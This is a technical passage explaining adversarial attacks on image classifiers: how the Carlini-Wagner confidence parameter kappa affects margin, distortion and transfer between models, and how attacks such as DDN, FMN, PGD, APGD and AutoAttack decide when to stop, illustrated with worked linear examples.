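While the margin is below $\kappa$, each extra logit of margin lowers the loss by one. Once the margin reaches $\kappa$, the loss is at its minimum of $-\kappa$ and only the distortion term can still be reduced, so the image settles where the margin equals $\kappa$.

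Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, explain that the loss needs a floor because it would otherwise be lowest when the target class scores far above the next-highest class, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a small change. They call adversarial examples made with $\kappa = 0$ low-confidence and those made with larger values high-confidence.

### A linear example

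Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are linear in the input. The correct class leads by 10 logits, and the difference $w$ between the two weight vectors has norm 20. After a change $\delta$, the margin is

$$m = -10 + w^\top\delta$$

A change of length $d$ raises the margin most when it points along $w$, and it then adds $20d$. The least distortion that gives a margin of $\kappa$ is therefore

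$$d = \frac{10 + \kappa}{20}$$

The distortion is 0.5 at $\kappa = 0$, 1.0 at $\kappa = 10$ and 2.5 at $\kappa = 40$, so each logit of $\kappa$ adds 0.05. At $\kappa = 10$ the image ends up as deep inside the wrong class as it started inside the correct one, and the distortion is twice the original image's distance to the boundary.

The attack reaches these points only if the trade-off constant $c$ is large enough. Along $w$, it minimises

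$$J(d) = d^2 + c\,\max(10 - 20d,\ -\kappa)$$

Before the floor, the slope of $J$ is $2d - 20c$, which is zero at $d = 10c$. If that distance falls short of $(10+\kappa)/20$, the attack stops there and the margin stays below $\kappa$. The smallest $c$ that reaches the floor satisfies $10c = (10+\kappa)/20$, so

$$c = \frac{2(10+\kappa)}{400}$$

or 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 for the three values of $\kappa$.

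For any larger $c$, the slope of $J$ is negative just before the floor and positive ($2d$) just after it. The minimum is therefore at the corner where the floor begins, and its position doesn't depend on $c$. Without the floor there is no corner, so the minimum is always at $d = 10c$ and the margin is $200c - 10$. Doubling $c$ then doubles both the distortion and the total gain in margin.

The table gives the final distortion and, after the slash, the final margin.

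| $c$ | No floor | $\kappa = 0$ | $\kappa = 10$ | $\kappa = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 / −6 | 0.2 / −6 | 0.2 / −6 | 0.2 / −6 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 10 | 0.5 / 0 | 1.0 / 10 | 1.0 / 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 / 40 | 0.5 / 0 | 1.0 / 10 | 2.5 / 40 |
| 1 | 10 / 190 | 0.5 / 0 | 1.0 / 10 | 2.5 / 40 |

The example ignores the limits on pixel values. In a real image, an attack without a floor would eventually run into them.

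The floor at $-\kappa$ stops the attack loss from falling once the logit margin reaches $\kappa$, so $c$ only has to be large enough to reach that margin. A higher $\kappa$ therefore needs a higher $c$. If $c = 0.1$ is too small to reach a margin of 10, raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 40 without changing $c$ produces the same image.

### Networks that are not linear

In a real network, the slope of the margin varies across the input space, and the greedy first steps caused by a large $c$ can still lead the image to a distant part of the target region. The distortion term then pulls the image back only until the margin falls to $\kappa$, the value the attacker chose. A smaller change with the same margin may exist elsewhere.

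The margin can also overshoot, though usually not for long, because past the floor only the distortion term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original. How quickly the margin returns depends on $c$. In the linear example with $\kappa = 10$, the distortion term has a gradient of 2 at the floor. Just before the floor, the loss term also has a gradient of 2 at the smallest working constant, $c = 0.1$, but a gradient of 200 at $c = 10$. Because Adam divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, the steps back towards the original at $c = 10$ are at first only about a hundredth of the usual size. The image has time to return if the attack runs for 10,000 steps, but probably not if it runs for 50.

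Carlini's code limits the effect of overshooting by searching for a small $c$ and returning the successful image closest to the original from any step. Overshooting therefore doesn't worsen the result if the optimiser later comes back. But if the optimiser takes a poor path at every $c$ it tries, the returned image will still be further from the original than necessary.

The requested margin may also be unreachable. A network's logits are bounded over all valid images, so for a large enough $\kappa$ the attack fails at every $c$, even if it could easily make the network mislabel the image.

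### Kappa depends on the scale of the logits

Since $\kappa$ is a difference between logits, its effect depends on how large a model's logits usually are. Multiply every logit in the linear example by 100. The labels and the decision boundary stay the same, but the correct class now leads by 1,000 and $w$ has norm 2,000. The least distortion becomes

$$d = \frac{1000 + \kappa}{2000}$$

At $\kappa = 40$ this is 0.52, compared with 2.5 before. The attacker would need $\kappa = 4{,}000$ to push the image out to 2.5 again.

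Defensive distillation made the logits about 83 times larger, so a $\kappa$ of 40 on the ordinary network corresponds to about 3,300 on the distilled one. An attack on the distilled network with $\kappa = 40$ barely gets past the decision boundary.

Small logits have the opposite effect. If every logit in the example is a tenth of its original size, reaching $\kappa = 40$ requires a distortion of 20.5. Turning an entire MNIST image from black to white takes a distortion of 28, so an attack could fail at this setting even though the boundary is still only 0.5 away. Success rates at the same $\kappa$ therefore don't show which of two models is more robust, unless their logits have similar sizes. A fairer comparison would divide $\kappa$ by each model's typical margin on clean images.

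The probability of the target class can't replace the margin in such comparisons, because it is already close to 1 at margins well below the large values of $\kappa$ that researchers use.

### How public code counts success

When $\kappa$ is above zero, an attack can be counted as successful either whenever the image has the wrong label or only when it has the wrong label with a margin of at least $\kappa$. Public implementations use different criteria, and the criterion determines whether $\kappa$ has much effect on the image they return.

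Carlini's code requires the full margin $\kappa$. Before it checks the label, it subtracts $\kappa$ from the target class's logit, which must still be the highest. In untargeted mode, it adds $\kappa$ to the correct class's logit, and another class must still have a higher one. The code uses the same test to choose which images to keep and whether to raise or lower $c$. Royal Bank of Canada's *carlini_wagner.py* (2018), part of the AdverTorch library, also adjusts the logits by $\kappa$ before checking whether the attack succeeded.

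Suppose the user asks for $\kappa = 40$ and the best image reaches a margin of 30. The classifier mislabels this image, but AdverTorch and Carlini's code both discard it because their test is strict. AdverTorch then returns the original image, while Carlini's code returns an array of zeros, which is a uniform grey picture on its pixel scale of −0.5 to 0.5. The classifier may well give that picture a wrong label, so someone who checks only the labels could count a failed attack as a success.

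Torchattacks, by contrast, uses $\kappa$ in the loss but counts any image with the wrong label as a success, and keeps the successful image closest to the original. Kim writes in the library's description that the optimiser reduces the gap between the logits until it equals $-\kappa$. That is true of the optimiser, but the program doesn't return the optimiser's final image. The image crosses the decision boundary before it reaches a margin of $\kappa$, and one of the earliest images past the boundary is usually the closest to the original. In the linear example with $\kappa = 40$, the program would return an image at a distance of slightly more than 0.5, although the optimiser would continue to 2.5.

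A higher $\kappa$ may even make the Torchattacks result slightly worse. With $\kappa = 0$, the optimiser keeps returning to the boundary and has many chances to find a point on it closer to the original image. With $\kappa = 40$, it crosses the boundary once and keeps moving past it, so the returned image is misclassified no more confidently and may be a little farther from the original.

Baidu (2019) published a version in the Perceptron robustness toolkit that also adds $\kappa$ to the loss. But according to a comment in the code, the success flag becomes true as soon as the image crosses the boundary. The search for $c$ relies on that flag, so in the linear example it would settle near $c = 0.05$ regardless of $\kappa$, and at that constant the attack stops at the boundary.

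An experiment with "Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 40$" may therefore have tested high-confidence adversarial examples or ordinary ones, depending on the library. The margins of the returned images are easy to compute and would show which.

### Why attackers raise kappa

If the margin is zero, rounding the pixel values can undo the attack. A very small $\kappa$ prevents this. If rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over half a grey level in either direction, they shift the margin in the linear example by about 0.02 on average, so $\kappa = 0.1$ would almost always exceed the shift and would add only 0.005 to the distortion.

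Raising $\kappa$ by a few logits can get an adversarial example past a threshold on the classifier's probability. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.99, $\kappa = 7$ is enough. Carlini and Wagner also found that six of ten detection methods were much less effective against high-confidence examples, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector.

The main reason to use values such as 20 or 40 is to make adversarial examples transfer, which means they also fool models other than the one the attacker used to make them. An attacker who works through a substitute model relies on transfer. The substitute's boundary won't be in exactly the same place as the real model's, so an image that only just crosses one may not cross the other.

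Carlini and Wagner tested on MNIST whether raising $\kappa$ helps adversarial examples transfer between models. They trained two ordinary networks, each on half of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tried them on the other, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40. The success rate rose about linearly up to $\kappa = 20$ and then levelled off near 100%. When they repeated the experiment with a defensively distilled network as the second model, the attack transferred again, but it needed $\kappa = 40$ to reach 100%.

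The larger logits of the distilled network can't explain the higher value, since the attack measured $\kappa$ on the ordinary network. The distilled network's boundary was also about 25% farther away, but based on the calculation below, this probably accounts for only part of the difference.

The two ordinary networks had the same architecture and training procedure, and their data came from the same source, which makes transfer about as easy as it can be. The experiment shows that a higher $\kappa$ helps under these conditions, but 20 is not a general threshold, because another pair of models could have a different logit scale and decision boundaries that differ more from each other.

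Carlini and Wagner also recommended that anyone proposing a defence should make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that they don't transfer to the defended one. This test needs no gradients from the defended model, so a defence can't pass it by hiding its gradients.

### Why a larger margin transfers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for transfer. They approximated the loss of each model as linear around the original input. If an attacker makes a change of L2 length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of the substitute, which they call the surrogate, the loss of the real model rises by

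$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell\|_2\, R$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the real model's loss and $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. With full access to the real model, the attacker could choose the best direction and get $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_2$. $R$ is therefore the share of the white-box effect that carries over.

This formula extends the linear example to a second model. Suppose the real model also starts with a lead of 10 for the correct class and a weight difference of norm 20, but its weights point in a different direction. The attacker's change has length $(10+\kappa)/20$, so the real model's margin becomes

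$$m_{\text{real}} = -10 + R\,(10 + \kappa)$$

The attack transfers once this is above zero, which requires $\kappa > 10(1/R - 1)$.

| Cosine $R$ | $\kappa$ needed | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 2.5 |

At $\kappa = 0$ the example transfers only if the two models have identical gradients. In practice some low-confidence examples transfer because the second model's boundary is sometimes closer than the first's. Raising $\kappa$ makes up for poor alignment, but the required perturbation grows as $1/R$, and no value of $\kappa$ helps if the gradients are at right angles.

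A boundary that is 25% farther away, like that of the distilled MNIST network, increases the required length by 25%. In the example, this raises a $\kappa$ of 20 to 27.5. Reaching 40 would take a larger difference in distance or a lower $R$. Carlini and Wagner did not measure the angle between the gradients, so the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

Demontis and colleagues tested their account with support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, random forests and small neural networks. In one experiment, they trained the surrogate and the real model on separate sets of 5,900 images of the digits 8 and 9, and the attacker sent no queries to the real model. Across digits, Android malware and faces, they found that attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the real model's.

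Their study is weaker evidence about confidence itself. They used fixed-budget attacks on the grounds that it is "widely acknowledged" that more confident attacks transfer better, an assumption they took from earlier work. Their formula supports this assumption, since the loss on the real model grows with $\varepsilon$ whenever $R$ is positive, but only while the linear approximation holds.

### The plain logit loss for targeted transfer

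Making a second model give one particular wrong label, known as targeted transfer, is harder than fooling it into any error. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how Zhao and colleagues (2021) challenged the earlier view that targeted transfer was very difficult on large image classifiers. They argued that earlier evaluations had stopped the attacks after a few iterations. With enough iterations, even the iterative gradient sign method, combined with simple techniques for improving transfer, often made other models predict the chosen class.

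A very simple loss improved the results further, to a level competitive with the best methods of the time:

$$L = -Z_t$$

Without $\kappa$, the loss that raises the target class's logit would have no floor. The gradient sign method stops the attack by limiting how far each pixel may move. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, so the size of its changes would depend on $c$.

These attacks usually use the cross-entropy loss, $-\log F_t$, where $F_t$ is the target's probability. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - F_t)$, which shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that the gradient of the logit loss is always −1. The logit loss did well in runs of about 300 iterations.

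A sign-based attack ignores the size of a gradient, so shrinking alone should not stop it, but rounding can. Once the target's computed probability rounds to exactly 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit is zero.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits during such attacks, making 50 adversarial examples on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with each of three losses: cross-entropy, the logit loss and Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed for targeted transfer. The target's logit and its margin rose quickly in the first few iterations with cross-entropy and Po+Trip, but kept rising with the logit loss. The logit loss was also much better at getting VGG-16, a different network, to predict the same target classes.

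This fits the idea that a larger margin helps targeted transfer, although the three losses differ in more than the margins they produce. The same experiment exposed a weakness of the logit loss, which over many iterations raised the logits of other wrong classes as well as the target's. If the target gains 30 logits and the runner-up gains 25, the logit loss falls by 30, but the margin grows by only 5, so the Carlini-Wagner loss would fall by only 5.

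*Logit Margin Matters* therefore tries rescaling the logits. One version divides them by a constant before computing the cross-entropy, which delays saturation. In a two-class problem with a margin of 40, dividing by 5 leaves the target's probability about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ below 1, instead of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The program can still compute a gradient from the larger gap.

But the best rescaling varied with the surrogate, so an attacker with a new surrogate had to search for it again. This is the same dependence on logit scale that makes $\kappa$ hard to compare between models. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, a later paper from the group, normalises the logits instead and reports higher targeted success rates than with the plain logit loss.

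### When pushing further stops helping

A high margin on the surrogate is useful only if the change that produces it also affects the target model. The linear example assumes a constant $R$, so more distortion always improves transfer. In a real network, the gradients change as the distortion grows, and the attack may start to exploit features that only the surrogate has.

Suppose $R$ is 0.5 until the surrogate's margin reaches 5 and zero after that. At that point the real model's margin has risen from −10 to −2.5. If the attacker raises $\kappa$ to 40, the attack overfits the surrogate. The distortion grows from 0.75 to 2.5 and the surrogate becomes far more confident, but the real model's margin stays at −2.5 and its label never changes.

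Demontis and colleagues link this risk to how much the surrogate's loss varies across training sets drawn from the same source. The loss tends to vary more for complex models, so an attack can reach a local optimum that exists only in one trained copy and fail even against another copy of the same kind of model. Simpler surrogates usually have smoother and more stable losses, and the experiments confirmed that attacks built on them tend to transfer better. A confident error on a surrogate with a highly variable loss is therefore poor evidence that the attack will work on other models.

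Carlini and Wagner's MNIST experiment shows no such decline between $\kappa = 20$ and $\kappa = 40$, and the higher setting only added distortion. But success was already near 100% at $\kappa = 20$, so any loss of efficiency might not have shown up in the success rate.

Results against MagNet, a defence that detects or repairs suspicious images, do show a reversal. In *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*, Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that MagNet was weakest against the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 15$ on MNIST and $\kappa = 20$ on CIFAR-10, and stronger again at higher values. Higher values also produce larger changes to the image, which are easier to detect, so overfitting may not be the cause.

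## Other strong attacks and where each one stops

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow mainly because it searches for a separate trade-off constant $c$ for each image. On MNIST, the best constants ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* by Rony, Hafemann and colleagues. Several newer minimum-norm attacks don't use this constant but still stop close to the decision boundary. Fixed-budget attacks don't use it either, and most continue until they have used up their budget.

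### DDN: growing and shrinking the allowed distance

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues called their attack DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", because it controls the length of the change separately from its direction. It keeps a current length $\epsilon$, which starts at 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a set length and add it to the change made so far.
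2. If the current image has a wrong label, multiply $\epsilon$ by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
3. Rescale the change to a length of exactly $\epsilon$, then clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to whole grey levels.

DDN grows or shrinks $\epsilon$ based only on the predicted label, so a more confident error doesn't affect $\epsilon$. At the end, DDN returns the misclassified image with the smallest change it found.

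In the linear example, the boundary is at a distance of 0.5, and the first image is at 1.05 with a margin of 11. The length then shrinks by 5% per step until it reaches 0.512, and the next step, to 0.486, falls short of the boundary. After that, the image alternates between the two sides. Each pair of one shrinking and one growing step multiplies the length by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, which brings the successful image 0.25% closer to the original. At the 33rd iteration, the distance is 0.5007 and the margin is 0.013.

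The factor of 0.95 comes from the pixel format. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by 0.95 a hundred times reduces it from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5 grey levels. If changing one pixel value by a single level flips the label, DDN can find that change within 100 iterations.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses, and cross-entropy gave the largest distortions among those that always succeeded. It causes less trouble in DDN, which never adds the loss to the distance, so an unbounded loss can't outweigh the distance. DDN also scales every gradient to the same length, which removes the large swings in gradient size unless the gradient has rounded to zero.

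Rony and colleagues compared DDN with their own PyTorch version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran up to nine rounds of 10,000 steps. The table gives the average L2 distortion for untargeted attacks and the time taken for 1,000 images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.396 (14 minutes) | 0.154 (30 minutes) | 0.469 (35 hours) |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.456 (1.5 seconds) | 0.150 (5 seconds) | 0.383 (10 minutes) |
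| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.424 (15 seconds) | 0.148 (48 seconds) | 0.362 (1.6 hours) |

DDN is clearly faster, but it is less certain that it achieves lower distortion on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner reported 0.32 on the same type of network, which is lower than any DDN result in the table. They used different images and up to 20 rounds, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 0.469 may partly reflect a weaker run of their attack. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's published average of 0.96, and DDN reached 0.84 with 1,000 iterations.

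With 100 steps and a fixed $c$, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached the hardest target class for 31.7% of MNIST images. DDN reached it for every image in 100 iterations, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned the Carlini-Wagner attack's settings for each dataset and left DDN's unchanged.

An attack can end with a margin near zero without having found the shortest way across the boundary. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN are all designed to stop at the boundary, but they reach different parts of it. On an MNIST network trained to resist adversarial examples, DeepFool's successful attacks had an average distortion of 4.96, compared with 2.08 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the smallest distortion of the three for each image reduced the average to 1.69.

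DDN's speed also made it practical to train classifiers on adversarial examples close to the boundary. Rony and colleagues ran 100 iterations of DDN at every training step. Their MNIST network was 87.2% accurate against L2 changes of up to 1.5, compared with 67.3% for the earlier robust network. However, the earlier network had been trained against L-infinity attacks, so testing in the L2 norm favoured the new one.

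### FMN: the same idea for other norms

DDN always rescales the change to length $\epsilon$. This works for the L2 norm but interferes with the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* by Pintor, Roli and colleagues therefore introduced FMN, which treats $\epsilon$ as an upper limit on the length of the change and works for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

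FMN first updates the limit. Let $m$ be the margin at the current image, $\delta$ the current change and $\delta^*$ the smallest successful change so far:

$$
\epsilon \leftarrow
\begin{cases}
\|\delta\|_p + |m| / \|\nabla m\|_q & \text{if no attempt has succeeded yet} \\
(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon & \text{if only an earlier attempt succeeded} \\
\min\big((1-\gamma)\,\epsilon,\ \|\delta^*\|_p\big) & \text{if the current image succeeds}
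\end{cases}
$$

The first line adds an estimate of the remaining distance, dividing the margin by its slope as DeepFool does. The slope uses the norm $q$ that pairs with $p$. L2 pairs with itself, and L1 pairs with L-infinity. In the linear example, the estimate is $10/20 = 0.5$, which is exact.

FMN then takes a gradient step that raises the margin and projects the result back within the limit. For L-infinity, projection cuts each pixel's change to at most $\epsilon$. For L0, it keeps only the $\epsilon$ largest changes and undoes the rest. If the step ends within the limit, FMN leaves the result as it is, whereas DDN would stretch the change.

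Pintor and colleagues describe this second step as a search for the most confident error within the current limit. Alone, this step would move the image well past the boundary, but each success lowers the limit and brings the image back. FMN also reduces $\gamma$ during the run so that the image oscillates less around the boundary, while DDN keeps its factor fixed. FMN uses the logit difference because it saturates less than cross-entropy.

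FMN can also start from an image that already has a wrong label. Ten rounds of binary search between that image and the original find a point near the boundary, and the rest of the run improves it. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, describes starting with no limit on $\epsilon$ so that the attack can first explore freely.

Pintor and colleagues reported that FMN was faster and found smaller changes than earlier L0, L1 and L-infinity attacks. In the L2 norm it performed about as well as the best existing attacks.

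### Four more minimum-norm attacks

EAD, FAB, ALMA and σ-zero each change a different part of the search:

- **EAD**, from *EAD* (2017), adds an L1 term to the squared L2 distance, which favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels.
- **FAB**, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), moves along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image.
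- **ALMA**, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), adjusts the weight on misclassification while it changes the image, which replaces the separate search for $c$.
- **σ-zero**, from *σ-zero* (2024), replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation that has a gradient, and adapts how strongly it limits the number of changes.

All four look for the smallest change, so their results lie close to the boundary. FAB needs relatively few steps, but Pintor and colleagues note that each step requires solving a fairly computationally demanding optimisation problem. ALMA works with almost any distance measure, including those designed to match human perception of colour and image similarity.

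### PGD step by step

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, described projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most popular white-box attack of the time. They credit it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and to earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues. For an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ and a step size $\eta$, PGD works as follows:

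1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel up or down by $\eta$, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Cut back any pixel whose total change exceeds $\epsilon$, and clip all pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The L2 version takes a step of length $\eta$ along the gradient. If the total change is then longer than $\epsilon$, the projection shortens it to $\epsilon$ and keeps its direction.

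PGD doesn't check the label during these steps. It runs all its iterations whether the image crosses the boundary at the second step or never crosses it. Cinà and colleagues point out that many attack implementations return the image from the last step even if an earlier one was better. For a fixed-budget attack, "better" normally means a higher loss, so a smaller change doesn't count as better.

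### Why PGD continues after the label has changed

An untargeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy loss of the correct class $y$. Croce and Hein give a formula for its gradient that is equivalent to

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. With two classes, this simplifies to $(1-p_y)\nabla_x m$, where $m$ is the margin. While the classifier is confidently right, $1-p_y$ is close to 0. Once it is confidently wrong, $1-p_y$ is close to 1. The gradient of the untargeted loss is therefore weakest at the start and strongest after the attack has succeeded.

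A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class $t$. The corresponding factor is $1-p_t$, which starts near 1 and shrinks as the target's probability rises. The table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to the margin in a two-class problem.

| Margin | Untargeted cross-entropy | Targeted cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss, no floor | Carlini-Wagner loss, $\kappa = 0$ |
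|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | changes from 1 to 0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | almost exactly 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 | 0 |

With ordinary gradient steps, a targeted attack would almost stop by the time the margin reached 10. PGD continues because its step uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A gradient of $10^{-13}$ moves a pixel by the full $\eta$, just as a gradient of 1 would. The L2 version also continues because it scales the whole gradient to the same length at every step.

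When the target's probability rounds to 1, the gradient term for its logit becomes zero, but a 32-bit number can still store the tiny terms for the other classes. The sign steps may then continue, although they only lower the other logits.

The weak gradient at the start can make an untargeted attack fail. Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with a budget of 0.031. On the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack achieved little and the model looked robust. Dividing the logits was enough to make the attack work.

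### PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD can also raise the margin directly. Croce and Hein use the Carlini-Wagner loss without its floor, so the attack uses up its budget just as it does with cross-entropy. The main advantage of this loss is that its gradient doesn't fade at the start of the attack.

Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. With the best standard version of PGD, switching from cross-entropy to the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%. The choice of loss made little difference on models trained for L2 robustness.

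With the floor at $-\kappa$, the gradient is zero once the margin reaches $\kappa$, so plain PGD stops moving the image. PGD has no distance term to pull the image back, so any overshoot remains. In the linear example with $\kappa = 5$ and L2 steps of length 0.5, the first step brings the margin to 0 and the second brings it to 10, where it stays. The Carlini-Wagner attack would bring the margin back to 5. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot. With steps of length 0.05, the margin in this example can exceed $\kappa$ by at most one logit.

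### Automatic step sizes and the DLR loss

Standard PGD's result depends heavily on the step size, and adding iterations often doesn't help because the loss stops rising after the first few. Croce and Hein developed APGD (Auto-PGD) to choose the step size automatically. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 iterations, the first four checks come after iterations 22, 41, 57 and 70.

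APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. On the same 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, both slightly lower than with standard PGD.

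Croce and Hein also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $m$ is the untargeted margin, $z_{(1)}$ the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the ratio stays the same in either case. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 30 and the next two highest logits are 20 and 10. The DLR loss is $-10/20 = -0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ if the logits are 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000.

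The DLR loss removes the dependence on scale that makes cross-entropy unreliable and $\kappa$ hard to compare between models. The Carlini-Wagner loss does depend on scale, but the sign steps of PGD ignore any constant factor, so the attack would fail only under a rescaling extreme enough to round the gradient to zero. The two losses performed similarly on average. With APGD, the DLR loss gave an average robust accuracy of 48.53%, about one percentage point lower than with the Carlini-Wagner loss. On individual models, the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21% worse and never more than 5% better.

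A high DLR loss doesn't guarantee a large margin. Suppose an image has logits of 30 for a wrong class, 10 for the correct class and 0 for the next. The margin is 20 and the DLR loss is $20/30 \approx 0.67$. Another image has logits of 12 and 4 for two wrong classes and 2 for the correct one. Its margin is 10, but its DLR loss is 1. An attack that keeps the image with the highest DLR loss would choose the second, even though the classifier favours the wrong class by a smaller margin.

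The targeted version compares the correct class with a target $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-highest class. With the original denominator, the ratio would then stay at −1 while the image kept its correct label, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### What AutoAttack runs and returns

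Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that needs no manual tuning. It runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, a black-box attack with up to 5,000 queries. The two targeted attacks each try nine target classes. Each white-box run uses 100 iterations.

AutoAttack was meant to identify defences whose designers had not tested them rigorously enough. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the accuracy was lower by more than 10%.

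The margin of AutoAttack's results varies with the attack that produced them. FAB looks for the smallest change, so its successes should lie near the boundary, while APGD can go as far past it as the budget allows. As published, APGD completes all its iterations even after it succeeds, and returns the image with the highest loss.

In the Torchattacks version, documented as adversarial-attacks-pytorch, a run produces both the image with the highest loss and a separately stored adversarial image. The option to return the highest-loss image is off by default, so anyone studying high-confidence errors should turn it on, or at least measure the margins of the returned images.

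### The stopping rules compared

With an L2 budget of 2 in the linear example, PGD ends at a margin of $-10 + 20 \times 2 = 30$. If each step has length 0.5, the margin after the first four steps is 0, 10, 20 and 30. Every later step leaves the permitted region, and the projection cancels it. The final image is four times as far from the original as the boundary is.

A Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 30$ would reach the same point, but the two settings have different effects across a set of images. Take a second image whose correct class leads by 30 instead of 10, with the same slope:

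| | Lead of 10 | Lead of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a budget of 2 | distance 2, margin 30 | distance 2, margin 10 |
| Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 30$ | distance 2, margin 30 | distance 3, margin 30 |

Fixing the budget holds the distance constant and lets the margin vary, while fixing $\kappa$ does the reverse. At a budget of 2, an image with a lead of more than 40 would keep its correct label.

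A fixed-budget attack can also end near the boundary if the attacker searches for the smallest budget that works. Cinà and colleagues did this by running each such attack with ten budgets. They doubled the budget after a failure or halved it after a success until they had a range containing the smallest successful budget, then narrowed that range by binary search. For L2, the search starts at a budget of 1. In the linear example, it ends at a budget of about 0.502, which gives a margin of about 0.04. The margin that PGD leaves therefore depends mostly on the budget.

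The table compares the attacks on the original linear example.

| Attack | What it optimises | Which image it returns | Distance / margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | Squared distance plus $c$ times the logit loss | Closest success | 0.5 / about 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa = 40$ | The same, with the floor at −40 | Closest image with a margin of 40 | 2.5 / 40 |
| DDN | Cross-entropy at a length that grows or shrinks | Closest success | 0.5 / about 0 |
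| FMN | Logit difference within a moving limit | Closest success | 0.5 / about 0 |
| PGD, untargeted or targeted, budget 2 | Cross-entropy | Last image | 2 / 30 |
| PGD, budget 2, no floor | Carlini-Wagner loss | Last image | 2 / 30 |
| PGD, budget 2, $\kappa = 5$, steps of 0.5 | Carlini-Wagner loss with a floor | Last image | 1 / 10 |
| APGD, budget 2 | Cross-entropy | Image with the highest loss | 2 / 30 |

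The two rows for $\kappa$ above zero in the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD assume that the code applies the floor as intended. The table omits the DLR loss because it needs at least three classes.

### How the Carlini-Wagner attack ranks today

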